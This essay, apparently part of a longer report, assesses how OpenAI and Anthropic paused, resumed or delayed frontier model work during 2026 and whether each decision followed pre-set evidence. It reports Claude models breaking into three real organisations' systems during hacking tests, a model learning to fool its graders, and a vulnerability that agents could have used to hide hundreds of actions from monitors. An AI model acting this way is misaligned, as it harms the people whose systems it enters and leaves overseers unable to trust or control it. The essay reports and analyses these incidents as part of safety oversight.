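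OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, whereas a company locked in to its commercial schedule would have released it with extra monitoring, as OpenAI had released Astra. OpenAI could wait because it already had Astra to sell. It also kept releasing models at the Critical level. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November OpenAI gave a few customers it had screened access to a model designed for discovering security weaknesses and attacking through them. Three months earlier, the possibility of a Critical rating had been enough to interrupt development.

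OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out a more general rule. IT之家 reports that the company now uses safety cases, which are written, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, and wants stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. OpenAI accepts that this will slow its releases. In response to the two-and-a-half-hour delay in September, it has also built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

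### Warnings nobody had read

Anthropic found out about its own incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed one, which led it to search the records of more than 141,000 hacking tests. It found that Claude models had got into the systems of three real organisations. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) says that a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the internet connection open. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic later acknowledged that its checks before release had not shown that its models were capable of such serious misbehaviour.

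The military cases have no close equivalent here. Officers before Arnhem read the Dutch reports and explained them away, whereas Anthropic had the evidence on file but generally reviewed only a sample of it. In its plan, Anthropic assumed that outside testing environments were sealed, and it relied mainly on that single defence.

Anthropic announced the incidents on 30 July and suspended the hacking tests that might reach the internet. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reported that tests with outside partners had resumed. Partners now had to keep models in isolated environments, try to break out of those environments before testing began, and monitor each run live. Anthropic had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, and some of it was still on hold. Dey, in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*, considers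 this response narrower than OpenAI's.

According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic had previously argued that it would have no immediate need to pause for safety as long as everyone followed its guardrails. Claude's unauthorized actions contradicted that. Pausing was a sensible response to evidence that no rule had specified, but the resumption raises the same difficulty as OpenAI's, because Anthropic wrote the new practices while the tests were suspended. It also resumed before finishing its analysis of what had gone wrong and before the outside evaluator METR had done a planned review.

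There was a good reason to hurry, though, because these tests are how a developer learns that a model has become dangerous. OpenAI would not have known to slow Astra without them. Every week without tests reduces one risk but hides another, a tradeoff that does not apply to a week without training.

According to its August account, Anthropic had also stopped work earlier in the year when no incident forced it to. In February, the month it dropped the pledge, it discarded three days of training on one model after noticing that the model was learning to fool its graders. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set criteria that each team had to meet before going back. Most teams had met them by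 early summer. In this case at least, Anthropic set the conditions for returning in advance, although its account does not list them.

According to the same account, automated monitors had flagged some training environments as faulty, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives. As a result, flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic thinks such flaws may have contributed to the incidents, and it has since tightened the rules for dismissing a flag.

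### A delay without a trigger

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a further slowdown. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, had delayed the start of its next model's training from November to January, and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research.

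Amodei said that no security or safety problem had prompted the delay, so it fails the test by the company's own account. But convenience does not explain the delay well. Amodei described the delays as costly, and Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on 19 November. A company locked in to a commercial schedule would be unlikely to announce a delay in its second week on the stock market. The delay also does not prove a general habit of accepting such costs. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term cost to do the right thing and sometimes does not.

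Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* adds that Anthropic will review its progress in January and extend the delay if it is not satisfied. The delay therefore has a scheduled review, but Anthropic itself will decide what counts as satisfactory, as OpenAI did in August.

The table applies the test to the main decisions of the year.

| Decision | Evidence named in advance? | Most likely explanation |
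|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, February | Partly, in a clause about rivals | A commitment dropped because it would become costly |
| OpenAI slows Astra, August | Yes, the Critical threshold | The plan worked as written |
| OpenAI restarts training and releases Astra, August–September | No published conditions | Real safety work, probably hurried by the commercial schedule |
| Anthropic suspends and resumes outside hacking tests, July–August | No | A justified stop, and a quick restart with some safety benefit |
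| OpenAI stops training again, September | No | A justified revision |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Partly, without a pass mark | A justified revision |
| Anthropic delays its next model, November | No | A voluntary precaution |

Both companies changed their plans readily, sometimes within days, so none of these decisions looks like lock-in to a safety plan. If anything, Anthropic's pledge was too easy to drop. Of these decisions, outsiders were least able to judge the restarts.

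### What outsiders could check

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the two companies. They chose which incidents and tests to describe, and they gave their reasons after they had acted. The announced pauses are also hard to verify from outside, since each company continued some work and decided for itself which work was risky. A developer that saw similar warnings and carried on without saying so would not appear in this evidence.

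A company has little reason to invent a failure, so its admissions, such as Anthropic's about dismissed flags, deserve more trust than its assurances that the problem is fixed. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but it bases this on its own retrospective tests.

Outside reviewers have begun to check a few of these assurances. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards on its products. As of 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, the two groups had not verified the fixes.
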